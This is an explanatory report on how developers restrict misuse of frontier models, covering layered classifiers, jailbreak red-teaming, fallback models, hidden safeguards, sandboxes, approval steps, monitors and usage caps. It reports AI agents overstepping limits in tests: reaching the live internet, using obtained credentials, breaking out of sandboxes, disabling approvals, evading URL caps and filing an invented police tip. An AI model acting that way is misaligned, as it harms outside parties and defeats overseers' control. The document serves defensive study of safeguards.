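Removing knowledge also does not make a model unwilling to help. *Deep Ignorance* discusses experiments in which other researchers filtered toxic and generally harmful text out of the training data. The resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues think this is because a tendency to comply with harmful requests, unlike a fact about a virus, does not depend on a few specific documents.

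A model's ability to use information supplied to it can be an advantage when the model is behind an API. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues suggest that a developer could filter dual-use knowledge out of the weights, keep it in a separate database, and connect the model to that database only for users the developer trusts.

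## Can requests for the capability be blocked instead?

Blocking is meant to stop customers from using a capability that remains in the model's weights. If the model is behind an API, the developer can add blocks after training and adjust them as problems appear, which is hard to do with removal. But a block works only if it detects a harmful request, and an attacker can keep changing the request until the block misses it. Developers therefore combine several kinds of block. In tests published in 2026, the best combinations made misuse slow and laborious, but testers still got through parts of them.

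### One request through Astra's safeguards

OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-6 Astra are a well-documented example. Suppose a user with no special access asks Astra to find flaws in a widely used program and chain them into a working attack.

The first safeguard against such a request is Astra's refusal training. OpenAI uses real and synthetic conversations to train the model to decline requests that its safety policy forbids. Some of the training consists of simulated tasks in which the model uses tools, because an agent can do harm through its actions even if its written answers look innocent. The training also includes jailbreak attempts, so that the model learns to decline disguised requests too.

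If Astra starts to answer anyway, a misuse monitor can still stop it. The monitor has two tiers:

1. A fast classifier scans the messages and decides whether they concern cybersecurity, or biology and chemistry. It does not judge whether they are harmful. OpenAI runs more than one of these classifiers, and a flag from any of them sends the conversation to the next tier.
2. A safety reasoner, a language model trained for this job, works out where the answer falls in a list of threats and blocks anything in the high-risk categories.

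For higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds classifiers that monitor Astra's activations while it writes. If the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the text sent to the user and runs a separate check on whether the content is harmful. The text then either resumes or stops for good. Activation patterns differ between models, so OpenAI has to train separate classifiers for each one.

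The monitor blocks more requests than Astra is trained to refuse. It blocks chained exploit development, as in the example, for anyone outside the trusted access programme. In biology, it blocks help with troubleshooting an experiment on a respiratory virus. Enforcing these dual-use restrictions in the monitor makes sense because OpenAI can then relax them for a vetted researcher without training another version of Astra.

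### Why a cheap stage comes before a costly one

A safety reasoner can weigh the context of a conversation, but running a second language model on every message would be slow and expensive. If the fast classifier costs c₁ per message, the reasoner costs c₂, and the classifier escalates a share p of all messages, then:

average cost per message = c₁ + p × c₂

Suppose the reasoner costs 100 times as much to run as the classifier, and the classifier escalates 3% of messages to it. Using both then costs four times as much as using the classifier alone, compared with 100 times as much for running the reasoner on every message.

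The two stages also need different settings. The system blocks a message only if both stages flag it, so their rates multiply:

share of harmful messages blocked = r₁ × r₂

share of harmless messages blocked = f₁ × f₂

Here r₁ and f₁ are the shares of harmful and harmless messages that the classifier escalates, and r₂ and f₂ are the shares of those escalated messages that the reasoner blocks. If the classifier escalates 99% of harmful messages and 3% of harmless ones, and the reasoner blocks 95% of the harmful messages it receives and 2% of the harmless ones, together they block 94% of all harmful messages and 0.06% of all harmless ones. The reasoner can correct the classifier's false alarms, but it never receives the harmful messages that the classifier misses. The classifier should therefore flag too much rather than too little, and OpenAI does this by escalating on any single flag.

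Anthropic uses a similar design for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. A probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations, screens all traffic for signs of cyber misuse. It passes anything suspicious to a separate language model, and the system uses both results to determine whether to block. Reading activations should make disguises less effective, because the model still has to work out what a reworded request means in order to help.

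Anthropic modelled this system on its Constitutional Classifiers of 2025, which were trained on examples generated from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. For the cyber version, the company collected harmful exchanges, altered them to resemble the jailbreaks it was most worried about, and kept adding new attacks from its own automated attackers. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model acts as an agent, because these make large-scale abuse possible.

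Long tasks are hard to judge early because each step may look harmless by itself. When Anthropic ran the browser-exploit benchmark ExploitBench, Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after an average of 27 turns, out of a maximum of 300. In tests by the security company 10a Labs, the classifiers also reacted to the pattern of an operation once enough pieces had appeared together. A block at turn 27 may well prevent a finished exploit, but the attacker keeps whatever the model produced before then.

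Adding safeguards helps most if they fail on different attacks, so OpenAI trains Astra's refusals in biology separately from its classifiers. If failures were independent, and the model complied with 10% of attacks and the classifiers missed 10%, only 1% would get through. But attackers look for prompts that defeat both, so the actual share could be much higher.

### A stricter boundary for accounts judged high-risk

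Most people who ask dual-use questions mean no harm, and a boundary strict enough for a likely attacker would obstruct their work. OpenAI has therefore trained Astra to apply one of two boundaries. Under the standard one, Astra helps with much dual-use security work. OpenAI can switch on the stricter one for accounts it considers higher-risk, which makes Astra refuse most of these requests. Biology has a similar setting, and Astra scored 0.977 out of 1 there on OpenAI's measure of safe answers.

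OpenAI gives its monitors more context for the same accounts, to help catch people who split a harmful project into requests that look acceptable separately. It may tighten the restrictions on an account for reasons such as repeated attempts to chain exploits, and in more serious cases it can ban the user.

A stricter boundary is less drastic than a ban, so OpenAI can justify using it on weaker evidence. But it only works on accounts that OpenAI has identified as risky. An attacker with a new account would presumably get the standard boundary. OpenAI might also apply the strict one to a legitimate security researcher whose work looks like an attack.

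### How often Astra refuses without help

OpenAI has tested Astra's refusals with the production classifiers switched off. It assembled a fixed set of jailbreak prompts, written by other AI models that were told to get past GPT models, and measured how many each tested model refused.

| Type of request | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 59.0% | 91.5% |
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% |
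| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6% | 94.7% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% |

The table probably exaggerates the improvement. OpenAI chose prompts designed to defeat earlier models, so Sol's low scores partly reflect the selection and do not show how it handles ordinary requests. OpenAI had also trained Astra against some of the attacker models. It reduced this second problem by taking half the prompts from an attacker kept out of training. Still, the prompts targeted Astra's predecessors, and a real attacker would adapt them to Astra.

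Cybersecurity is Astra's weakest category, with about one attack in 12 succeeding, possibly because harmful and legitimate requests are especially hard to tell apart in security work. GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model, refused 87.5% of the cyber attacks, compared with 79.8% for the more capable GPT-6 Sol. But OpenAI notes that some of Luna's higher scores may come from a broader tendency to refuse, even when the request is legitimate, rather than from better judgement.

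A second test used attackers that could hold a conversation, read the model's answers and change their approach. OpenAI gave each attacker a budget of n attempts and counted the model as successful only if it gave no unsafe help in any of them. This is a much harder standard. If every attempt had the same independent chance q of succeeding, the model's chance of withstanding all of them would be:

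(1 − q)ⁿ

With q at 8.5%, the model would withstand one attempt 91.5% of the time, 10 attempts 41% of the time, and 20 attempts 17% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and 8.5% is the failure rate from the fixed set, so these figures only illustrate how quickly repeated attempts raise the chance of success. Astra also did better than earlier models on the conversational test. OpenAI had kept the attackers in that test out of training, and they differed considerably from the ones it had trained against, so this result is better evidence of general robustness than the result on the fixed set.

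### Attacks on the complete system

Some jailbreaks work for only one task, while a universal jailbreak unlocks most or all of the blocked tasks. Universal jailbreaks are more worrying because serious misuse usually takes many steps. Suppose a project needs 10 forbidden answers and one attempt in five succeeds. The attacker then needs about 50 attempts, and each of the 40 or so failures gives the developer a chance to notice the account. A universal jailbreak avoids most of those failures.

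OpenAI relies on this reasoning in biology. It expects an attacker to need repeated, tailored help, so it worries less about a single answer that slips past one layer. The argument is weaker in cybersecurity, because an attacker can use one working exploit against many targets.

#### Tests of Astra

OpenAI attacked Astra and its safeguards together, using known jailbreaks and systematic variations on them. None led to a successful exploit on ExploitBench. A search for new methods found other jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits, and OpenAI added protections against those. One part of the automated testing used the equivalent of about 200,000 hours on an A100 AI chip, counting only the computation for the model under attack. Much of the internal testing also used Astra's private reasoning and OpenAI's internal policies, which an outsider would not have.

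Four private companies also tested the system and were told which stage had blocked them. OpenAI asked them for jailbreaks that got the model to give forbidden help without making it less competent, as some jailbreaks do. None of the four found one that met OpenAI's criteria.

The biosecurity organisation SecureBio got a less reassuring result with its own questions. Astra with safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of the remaining 17% may reflect disagreement about which requests to refuse, and SecureBio noted when testing Sol that the answers that get through vary in risk. But a system that withstands jailbreaks can still answer questions that outside experts would have blocked.

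#### Tests of Fable 5

Anthropic tested Fable 5 with hacking tasks designed so that its older Opus models could usually complete them. If an attacker could not get Fable 5 to do such a task, the reason was probably the safeguards rather than a lack of ability. Anthropic used its own automated attacker and ran a bug bounty with the security company Gray Swan that paid outsiders for the jailbreaks they found. The UK AI Security Institute and another security company, Trajectory Labs, also tested the safeguards.

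| Tester | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Up to 400 turns per task, with the option to go back after a block | Completed 5% of tasks, against 57% on Opus 4.8 and 73% on Opus 4.7 |
| Public bug bounty | About 100,000 attempts on Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Two jailbreaks for single tasks, none universal |
| Private bug bounty | 2,000 submissions on Fable 5 | No successful jailbreak |
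| Trajectory Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | One Firefox exploit and some simpler tasks, no universal jailbreak |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5's final safeguards, in a short testing period | Partial success, described below |

The bug bounty probably makes the safeguards look stronger than they are. Participants had no API access, so they could not automate attacks on a large scale, and they could not go back to an earlier point in the conversation after a block. Anthropic's automated attacker could go back, and it succeeded 5% of the time. Some of its tasks were simple and dual-use, so this rate mostly shows that the safeguards are much stronger than those on earlier models.

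The UK AI Security Institute got further, finding a jailbreak within a few hours that produced answers to single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, its testers could sometimes get Fable 5 to carry out several steps of a malicious task, but could not reliably get it to complete a long one. They were still testing when Anthropic released the model. The institute warned against using the time it needed to measure the strength of the safeguards, because it had to adapt its methods to a new kind of test.

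A different outside partner tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks on single harmful requests, and Fable 5 complied with none of the requests. But the institute quickly succeeded with a new jailbreak, which suggests that resistance to published jailbreaks is a poor guide to what a skilled attacker can achieve.

#### What happens when someone finds a new jailbreak

Testers keep finding new jailbreaks, and both companies expect this to continue. Anthropic said it expected Fable 5's classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, and that it would update them quickly if a universal jailbreak became public. OpenAI runs a round-the-clock team to respond to new findings. A developer that relies on blocking therefore has to maintain the blocks for as long as it offers the model.

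Developers also need a way to decide which jailbreaks are urgent. Anthropic now assesses each jailbreak by how much capability it gives the attacker, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily an attacker could discover it. In September 2026, Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5, Opus 5 or the newer Fable 5.1.

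Even when a model's safeguards work as intended, users can sometimes build an exploit by combining its help with another model's. Trajectory Labs sent Fable 5.1 more than 6,500 requests over about 74 hours and never got a complete exploit from that model alone. In four sessions it got a working exploit by also using a weaker model, which supplied the critical steps. Anthropic's policy allows most of the help Fable 5.1 gave. Anthropic expects that weaker models could produce comparable results without Fable 5.1. If that is wrong, preventing such exploits may require blocking some ordinary defensive and educational work.

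### Refusing, falling back or asking

When a safeguard flags a request, the simplest response is to refuse, but this leaves legitimate users without an answer. Fallback is a compromise in which a weaker model answers instead.

Anthropic built its June 2026 release around this idea. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights but different safeguards. Fable 5 went on general release, while Mythos 5, with some of the blocks lifted, went to a small group of vetted partners. In Anthropic's apps, when a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 answers it and the user sees a notice. The API instead blocks the request and returns a reason by default, because outside software may not be set up for a different model's answer. Developers can turn on automatic fallback.

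Fallback limits the risk from a flagged request to what the weaker model can do. The classifiers fired consistently in Anthropic's cyber tests, so the company concluded that Fable 5 gives users no more help with hacking than Opus 4.8 does. That conclusion depends on the classifiers working, since an attacker who gets past them can use the full abilities of Mythos 5.

The choice of the weaker model matters too. In September 2026, Fable 5.1 still fell back to Opus 4.8, although Anthropic had already released the more capable Opus 5. This was probably because Opus 5 is far better at writing exploits. As developers improve their general models, they may have to keep an old one running just as a safe fallback.

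Falling back to a weaker model can hurt legitimate users more than the number of fallbacks suggests. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of coding tasks, Fable 5 switched to Opus 4.8 in 20.9% of trials and scored 84.3%, compared with 88.0% for Mythos 5 and 82.7% for Opus 4.8. Switching in about a fifth of trials therefore erased roughly two-thirds of Fable 5's advantage over Opus 4.8. With scores this close, some of the difference may be chance, but the safeguards may also have triggered mainly on tasks where the stronger model helps most.

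Fallback is unsuitable for requests that even the weaker model should not answer. Anthropic still blocks harmful requests about chemical and biological weapons outright on Fable 5, as it does on its other recent leading models, and uses fallback for the broader range of biology and chemistry requests.

Asking the user to confirm helps with a different danger, a model that goes beyond its instructions. OpenAI uses a separate monitor to read Astra's reasoning and actions as it works and check for problems such as unrequested deletions or transfers of sensitive data. If the monitor finds a serious problem, it can pause the task. OpenAI may then ask users of ChatGPT or Codex, its coding tool, to review the action before the task continues. Tasks run through the API stop instead, except that in one type of API request the system can send an alert but cannot pause the task automatically.

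A confirmation step makes sense here because the user is the person most likely to object to the action. It would be useless against deliberate misuse, since an attacker would just approve. The request for confirmation can also come too late, because the monitor runs alongside the model instead of checking each action in advance. OpenAI acknowledges that harm can occur before the monitor intervenes.

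A related approach is to have the model ask the user before it does something consequential, such as making a purchase. OpenAI tested this in simulated workplaces with deliberately ambiguous instructions. Giving GPT-5.6 Sol a policy on when to ask reduced the rate of harmful or unauthorised outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%. For Astra, the rate fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%. Asking seems to help most when the model's judgement is poor, but each question interrupts the user.

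### Should users know when a safeguard has acted?

A developer might want to hide its safeguards, because an attacker who sees a block knows that the last attempt failed. Anthropic's automated attacker used this information to decide when to go back and try something else. But if the safeguard is hidden, a legitimate user cannot tell why an answer is poor, and has no reason to rephrase the question, switch to another model or apply for wider access.

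Anthropic tried a hidden safeguard when it launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It was concerned that the model could speed up work on powerful AI systems at other companies, which might not have comparable protections. The safeguard covered a narrow range of work on frontier models, such as building pretraining systems and designing AI chips. The original system card, as quoted by the software developer Willison (2026) in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, described measures to "limit Claude's effectiveness" on such requests. According to the blogger thezvi in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic would modify queries and steer the model (alter its internal activity as it runs) without telling the user.

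Anthropic's changelog shows that by 11 June the company had replaced this with a fallback to an Opus model. Classifiers now screen requests about frontier AI development under the same arrangement as those about cybersecurity. App users see which model answered, and API customers get a reason for the block. Anthropic made the change after strong public criticism, and apologised for having made "the wrong tradeoff" in a statement to *Wired* quoted by the website Tech Jack Solutions.

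Critics objected more to the secrecy than to the restriction. Thezvi thought Anthropic had legitimate reasons for withholding this kind of help. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* accepted the cyber and biology filters, which tell users when they have triggered, as frustrating but within the company's rights. It criticised the safeguard on AI development as the damaging part of the release.

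The criticism has merit because hidden interference can mislead people who have done nothing wrong. A researcher who gets a bad result may abandon a good idea, and an outside tester may underestimate what the model can do. Tampering with a model as it runs can also have side effects. Anthropic reports that early prototypes of the safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures and apparent distress in the model, but that the version it launched did not increase signs of distress.

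Secrecy would probably do little to stop hackers, because they can run an exploit and see whether it works. It might delay someone working on a pathogen for longer, since checking a bad answer could take weeks in a laboratory. But it would also delay a vaccine researcher just as long if a classifier flagged their request by mistake.

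## What does disabling functions achieve?

Switching off a function such as web browsing stops the model from browsing for anyone, so this measure, unlike a block, does not depend on recognising harmful requests.

A model acts through the functions that a developer or customer connects to it, such as a browser, a place to run code, and access to email or payment systems. Disabling a function removes one way for the model to use its knowledge and skills but leaves them intact.

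| Function | Harm that disabling it prevents | Harm that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Web browsing | Attacking websites or submitting false forms | Explaining an attack to the user |
| Running code | Testing an exploit, fixing it and launching it | Writing an exploit for the user to run |
| Access to files | Deleting or leaking private documents | Misusing text that the user pastes in |
| Memory between conversations | Leaking details from earlier conversations | Continuing a harmful project from the user's own notes |
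| Links to other programs | Sending messages, spending money, changing permissions | Drafting a fraudulent message for the user to send |
| Long unsupervised work | Taking many harmful steps before anyone looks | Taking the same steps one at a time at the user's request |

Disabling functions therefore works best against harm that the model causes but its user doesn't intend. Sometimes the model makes a mistake or oversteps its instructions. Harm may also come from a prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page, email or file and the model follows them as if they came from its user.

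Disabling functions does less to stop users who want to cause harm, especially in biology, where a person usually carries out the dangerous work in a laboratory. A model with no tools can still help that person fix a failed experiment. Disabling functions would help more if the model controlled laboratory equipment directly.

### Limits on tools, autonomy and context

The scheme by O'Brien and colleagues for correcting released models includes several restrictions of this kind, the simplest of which is a limit on tool use. A model uses a tool by writing a structured request, which ordinary software then carries out. The developer can remove the tool or make the software reject certain requests. Even if a jailbreak gets the model to attempt a forbidden action, the model can't use a tool that the developer has removed.

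Autonomy limits stop a model from setting itself new sub-goals in a loop, or let it answer questions but not carry out tasks. A cyberattack usually takes many steps, each depending on the result of the last. Without the loop, a person has to start each step, which slows an attacker and gives an honest user a chance to notice a mistake.

A shorter context window limits how much text the model can take into account at once, so earlier parts of a long task drop out. Resetting the session after a set number of prompts has a similar effect. Both are easy to get around if the model can save notes to a file or the user can paste in a summary. Resets could also make a harmful project harder to detect, unless the developer can monitor activity across sessions.

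A developer can also fine-tune the model for one application, such as customer service. This makes it less useful for other purposes but often leaves the underlying ability in place. The narrower model is therefore safer if the developer also removes the tools it does not need.

OpenAI's tests of "dots" offer some evidence on autonomy limits. Dots are always-on agents powered by GPT-6 Astra, each with its own cloud computer and browser. OpenAI gave them chains of tasks in which the limits of their authority often changed without the user saying so. Moderate violations, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one, occurred in 8.6% of trials with seven tasks and 19.7% of trials with twelve. No trial contained a severe violation. Longer chains give an agent more chances to go wrong, but the share of trials with a violation rose faster than the number of tasks.

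More time, by contrast, made little difference. In a separate test, Astra tried to get around warnings in 17.2% of trials with a simulated time budget of four minutes and in 15.0% with one year. Astra used less simulated time when given a year, so the lower rate may only mean that it engaged less with the task. Still, the two tests together suggest that starting a fresh session for each unrelated task may help more than limiting working time.

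Experts already considered these limits practical in 2024. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 76 experts on 27 measures, including restrictions on autonomy and tool use. At least 91% judged each measure technically feasible. The eight measures that the survey identified as priorities included input and output filtering, but not restrictions on autonomy and tools. Models were much weaker agents at the time, and the experts were told to assume that every measure was well executed, although execution has been a large part of the problem in practice.

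### ChatGPT agent's launch restrictions

In July 2025, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which could browse websites, run code in a terminal (a text interface for giving a computer commands) and read sources such as a user's Google Drive. OpenAI treated it as High capability in biology as a precaution. But it restricted the agent's functions mainly because of prompt injection, which could do more damage to a product with so many tools. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes these restrictions:

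- OpenAI switched off ChatGPT's memory for the agent, so that an attacker could not extract personal details from it.
- The terminal could send only GET requests, which ask a website for data, and only to download images, certain datasets and related information.
- When the agent was logged in to a sensitive site, such as an email or bank account, it paused if the user became inactive or left the conversation. OpenAI called this "Watch Mode".
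- The agent had to ask for confirmation before actions such as buying something or sending an email.
- OpenAI blocked certain websites associated with harmful or illegal activity.

According to VentureBeat, OpenAI disabled memory after its testers demonstrated attacks that leaked data a little at a time, and introduced Watch Mode in response to other attempts to steal data.

OpenAI's test scores show why it did not rely on training alone. In the visual browser, the agent ignored irrelevant instructions on web pages in 95% of cases. It resisted only 78% of attempts to steal data already in the conversation, and 67% of attempts that required it to fetch the data first. Switching off memory partly addresses this last weakness, because it leaves the agent less data to fetch. The scores cover only the model's behaviour, so they do not measure how much protection the restrictions added.

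Limiting the terminal to GET requests would not have been enough without the limit on downloads. An attacker can trick an agent into requesting a web address that has private data written into it, which sends the data to whoever runs the site. OpenAI later restricted automatic loading of links in ChatGPT to addresses already seen on the public web.

OpenAI said several of the launch restrictions could change, and by September 2026 it was willing to give dots much broader access. Its models had become harder to hijack by then, but it was still possible. In a test by the security company Gray Swan, prompt injections had an estimated success rate over 15 attempts of 8.5% against Astra, compared with 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

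### Anthropic's suspension of internet access

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July 2026 after finding signs that Claude had reached the real internet during tests that were supposed to be simulations. A company that ran tests for Anthropic had left internet access open by mistake. Anthropic reported that the models had kept their safety training but were running without the classifiers and monitoring that normally guard against misuse.

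The consequences show how much harm a network connection makes possible. In one incident, a software package from the exercise was online for about an hour and ended up on 15 real systems, according to Fortune (2026). One belonged to a security company, whose credentials Claude then obtained and used. In another incident, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the system was outside the exercise. None of the affected organisations had noticed before Anthropic told them.

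The testers had told Claude that it had no internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) suggests that this false statement may have made the model doubt that the systems it found were real. Anthropic now asks testers to give an instruction, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of making a claim about the environment.

Telling a model not to use the internet helps, but it is less reliable than disconnecting the model. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment where internet access appeared to be on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 trials. When they ruled it out more explicitly, Astra did so in 2 of 500. At that rate, 10,000 such trials would lead to about 40 attacks. But Astra often suspected that the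 environment was simulated, so it may behave differently on real systems.

Anthropic restarted its internal cyber evaluations in August with stronger isolation and monitoring. On 9 October, it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, after finding more cases in which Claude had worked around restrictions on real websites. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes several:

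- Claude Mythos Preview exploited a flaw in a university server to finish a calculation after the university's public tool returned an error.
- Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, submitted a form several times although its instructions were to stop before the final step. It had expected another confirmation page.
- In a different test, Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. Its instructions ruled out logging in and sharing personal information, but not submitting forms.

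Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal. It will keep the suspension in place until it can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. In the meantime, it has dropped some public evaluations and moved others offline. Offline tests are less realistic, because a copy of a website may not reveal how a model behaves on the live site, where customers will use it.

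Anthropic also built tools that detect and block unsafe web actions. In the company's tests, the tools stopped every reported case. Blocking these cases is a minimum requirement, because the designers already knew about them.

### Restricting a function without removing it

A developer can often keep a function and limit what the model does with it. Read-only access, for example, prevents a model from deleting files or making purchases, but not from reading data it shouldn't. In one of Anthropic's cases, Mythos 5 found access tokens (digital passes) in a settings file that a local government's map sends to every visitor's browser. It used them to query the map's server directly for data that normally costs money. Read-only access would not have prevented this, because the model changed nothing.

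A list of permitted sites would have stopped the scan of 9,000 targets. It might not have protected the university, because the model needed the university's site for its task and such a list doesn't restrict what a model does on a permitted site. Narrow technical limits can also fail in ways their designers did not expect. For example, Anthropic had capped the length of web addresses in some of its tools to block certain attacks, but several models got around the cap by using free link-shortening services.

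#### Isolated environments

A sandbox is an isolated computing environment in which a model can run code without reaching anything outside. An agent in a sandbox keeps much of its value, since it can still write and test software. But someone can misconfigure the sandbox, as in the July incidents, or the model can break out of it. OpenAI's models used a previously unknown flaw to break out of theirs before they attacked Hugging Face.

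Anthropic concluded that it had relied too much on a single layer of defence. By default, its cyber evaluations should now run in a sandbox whose only outside connection is to the model. Testers should check the configuration before every evaluation and, under close supervision, have the model try to escape the sandbox, ideally with a second sandbox around the first. They should also confirm that the task is solvable, because agents facing an impossible task often look for a way around it.

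#### Human approval

Asking the user for approval works best for actions that are easy to recognise, such as payments. Data leaks are harder to recognise because they can happen during an ordinary step such as sharing a document. In OpenAI's simulated workplaces, giving GPT-5.6 Sol a policy on when to ask the user reduced unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4% of trials, while data leaks fell only from 14.1% to 8.8%. For Astra, the policy reduced unauthorised transactions from 6.8% to 4.3%, but leaks stayed about the same (4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it).

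These results depend on the model requesting approval. A stricter design puts the check outside the model. In Codex, a feature called Auto-review has a second model examine certain commands that would run outside the sandbox and block those it classifies as unsafe. When OpenAI tested how models react to such a block, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of trials, mostly by retrying a similar command, and Astra never did.

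The agent must not be able to change the approval settings or mistake something else for approval. In another OpenAI simulation, a user asked Astra to set up an hourly helper to fix failing code checks, and Astra gave the helper every available permission and turned off approval for individual actions. In the UK AI Security Institute's hacking exercises, Astra often asked for permission but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages.

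#### Automatic pausing

With automatic pausing, an agent works freely until a monitor detects a problem. OpenAI applies the monitor described in the previous section to Astra's use of tools in ChatGPT, Codex and its main API. The monitor does not cover an older API in which the model cannot reason and use tools at the same time. If a user reviews a paused task and lets it continue, the monitor stays on.

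Anthropic's classifier for its own cyber evaluations blocks an attempt to escape the test environment before the action runs, then ends the task and alerts a person. Checking first is safer than relying on a monitor like OpenAI's, which can act too late, but it could slow down every action. That delay matters more in a commercial product than in a test.

False alarms also cause problems. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports OpenAI's warning that Astra's safeguards may slow, pause or stop legitimate tasks, including long-running ones unrelated to cybersecurity. An agent that stops overnight may lose hours of work before anyone sees the alert.

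To find out what a monitor might miss, OpenAI told Astra to sabotage a simulated copy of OpenAI's internal systems and hide what it was doing. A sensitive monitor that could see Astra's reasoning and actions caught almost every attempt. The monitoring system OpenAI uses in practice was less reliable, and sometimes failed to give an attempt the top priority, which alerts the security team immediately.

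OpenAI has no current plans to let customers switch off Astra's written reasoning. Monitoring is one reason to withhold this option, because without the reasoning a monitor could judge only the model's actions. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that, without writing out any reasoning, Astra has a 50% chance of solving competition mathematics problems rated at about 31 minutes, up from 3.6 minutes for Sol. The estimate may be too high if Astra saw some of the problems in training, but it suggests that the model can do a good deal of reasoning that a monitor could not read.

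### A coding agent at three levels of restriction

Suppose a company sells an agent that edits code, runs tests, installs software packages, reads documentation online and runs overnight. Testing then shows that it can write working exploits.

The mildest response is to limit the agent's network access to listed documentation sites and package sources, and to require approval for any command that reaches outside the sandbox. The agent can then do less unattended work for customers, because it may wait overnight for approval and cannot consult unlisted sites. But it is much less likely to attack a stranger's server by mistake. These limits do little to stop a malicious customer, who can approve every command, build the exploit in the sandbox and launch it from another computer.

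Next, the company could take the agent offline and let it run code only in a sealed sandbox with the packages already installed. The agent could still fix bugs and run most tests, but not fetch new packages, check current documentation, test against a live service or release the finished software. If the sandbox holds, the agent cannot attack outside systems by itself, but it can still develop exploits for any program whose code the customer supplies. OpenAI ran ExploitGym, a set of 869 exploit-writing challenges, offline. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote working exploits for up to 30.3% of them, and Astra did better.

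At the strictest level, the agent becomes a chatbot that cannot run code or open files. The customer has to paste in code, apply each suggested change, run the tests and report the errors, which removes most of what made the product worth buying. An attacker has to do the same with an exploit. That might stop a novice, and it rules out anything like the 29 hours of unassisted work in which Astra first broke out of a browser's sandbox. But a skilled attacker can still run each draft and paste the error message back.

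If the company is mainly worried about the agent's own mistakes, the offline sandbox is probably the best of these options, since it prevents most outside damage and still allows much of the useful work. If the company is worried about customers misusing the model, even the chatbot needs classifiers that block exploit writing.

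## What do usage limits and API restrictions achieve?

A developer that leaves a model's functions switched on can still restrict how customers use them. It can cap how much they use the model, for example by limiting requests per hour or the length of a conversation. It can also restrict the kind of access it offers. For example, it can refuse to fine-tune the model for customers, hide the model's reasoning, or decline to serve certain countries.

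Like disabling a function, usage limits and API restrictions still have some effect when a classifier misses harmful use. But they restrict honest customers too, and attackers can often get around them by opening more accounts.

### Limits on amount

O'Brien and colleagues list hard caps on the prompts users send, the calls a model makes to outside software, the number of people using the model, and the number of applications built on it. A developer can also cap the length of each answer or the computing time a customer uses.

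Caps work best against harm that grows with volume. Tech Policy Press (2024) gives the example of large-scale phishing, in which criminals send fraudulent messages to trick people into revealing passwords or sending money. Suppose one recipient in 1,000 falls for one. A criminal who can generate 10,000 personalised messages a day gets about ten victims a day, and a cap of 100 messages a day reduces that to about one victim every ten days. The cap matters much less if the criminal needs only one good message and can send it to everyone with ordinary email software.

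A cap can also stop an agent from running continuously. O'Brien and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a company raises the hourly prompt limit on its API. Agents that used to stop several minutes into each hour can then run without a break, and people use them in a campaign to destabilise a small country. The company restores the old limit for everyone except pre-approved customers in safety-critical work, such as emergency services. It lifts the limit several months later, after identifying the attackers.

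Real hacking can also take a lot of computation. Astra took 29 hours to break out of a hardened browser's sandbox, so a limit of one hour of agent work a day would have stretched the attack over almost a month. But the same limit would prevent agents from working unattended for hours, which is what many customers pay for.

Caps do little about harm that needs only one good answer. An explanation of why a pathogen experiment failed might fit on a page, and no workable cap would stop a customer from receiving one page. A cap can only reduce the number of times that an attacker can try to get the answer. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then:

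chance of at least one success in n tries = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The term (1 − p)ⁿ is the chance that the safeguards withstand all n tries, as in the earlier calculation for Astra. With p = 0.001, the chance that at least one try succeeds is 9.5% after 100 tries and 63% after 1,000.

A cap therefore helps most if it keeps the number of tries well below 1/p, which is 1,000 in this example. Cutting the tries from 10,000 to 1,000 lowers the chance of success only from almost 100% to 63%. A developer rarely knows p, and p can change. Once an attacker has a reliable jailbreak, p may be close to 1, and a few requests are enough. If the safeguards reliably recognise a request, repeating it does not help the attacker.

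Most caps also reset after an hour or a day. An attacker limited to 100 tries a day has an even chance of success after 693 tries, or about a week. The cap delays the attacker, which is useful only if the developer uses the time. Tech Policy Press recommends caps to give a team time to analyse an incident and plan its response.

### Microsoft's cap on Bing chat

In February 2023, Microsoft introduced a usage cap to control a chatbot it had added to its search engine, Bing, just over a week earlier. Users had found that the chatbot could give hostile or distressed responses in long conversations. Prakash (2023) cites a conversation with a *Washington Post* journalist in which the chatbot claimed to feel "betrayed and angry".

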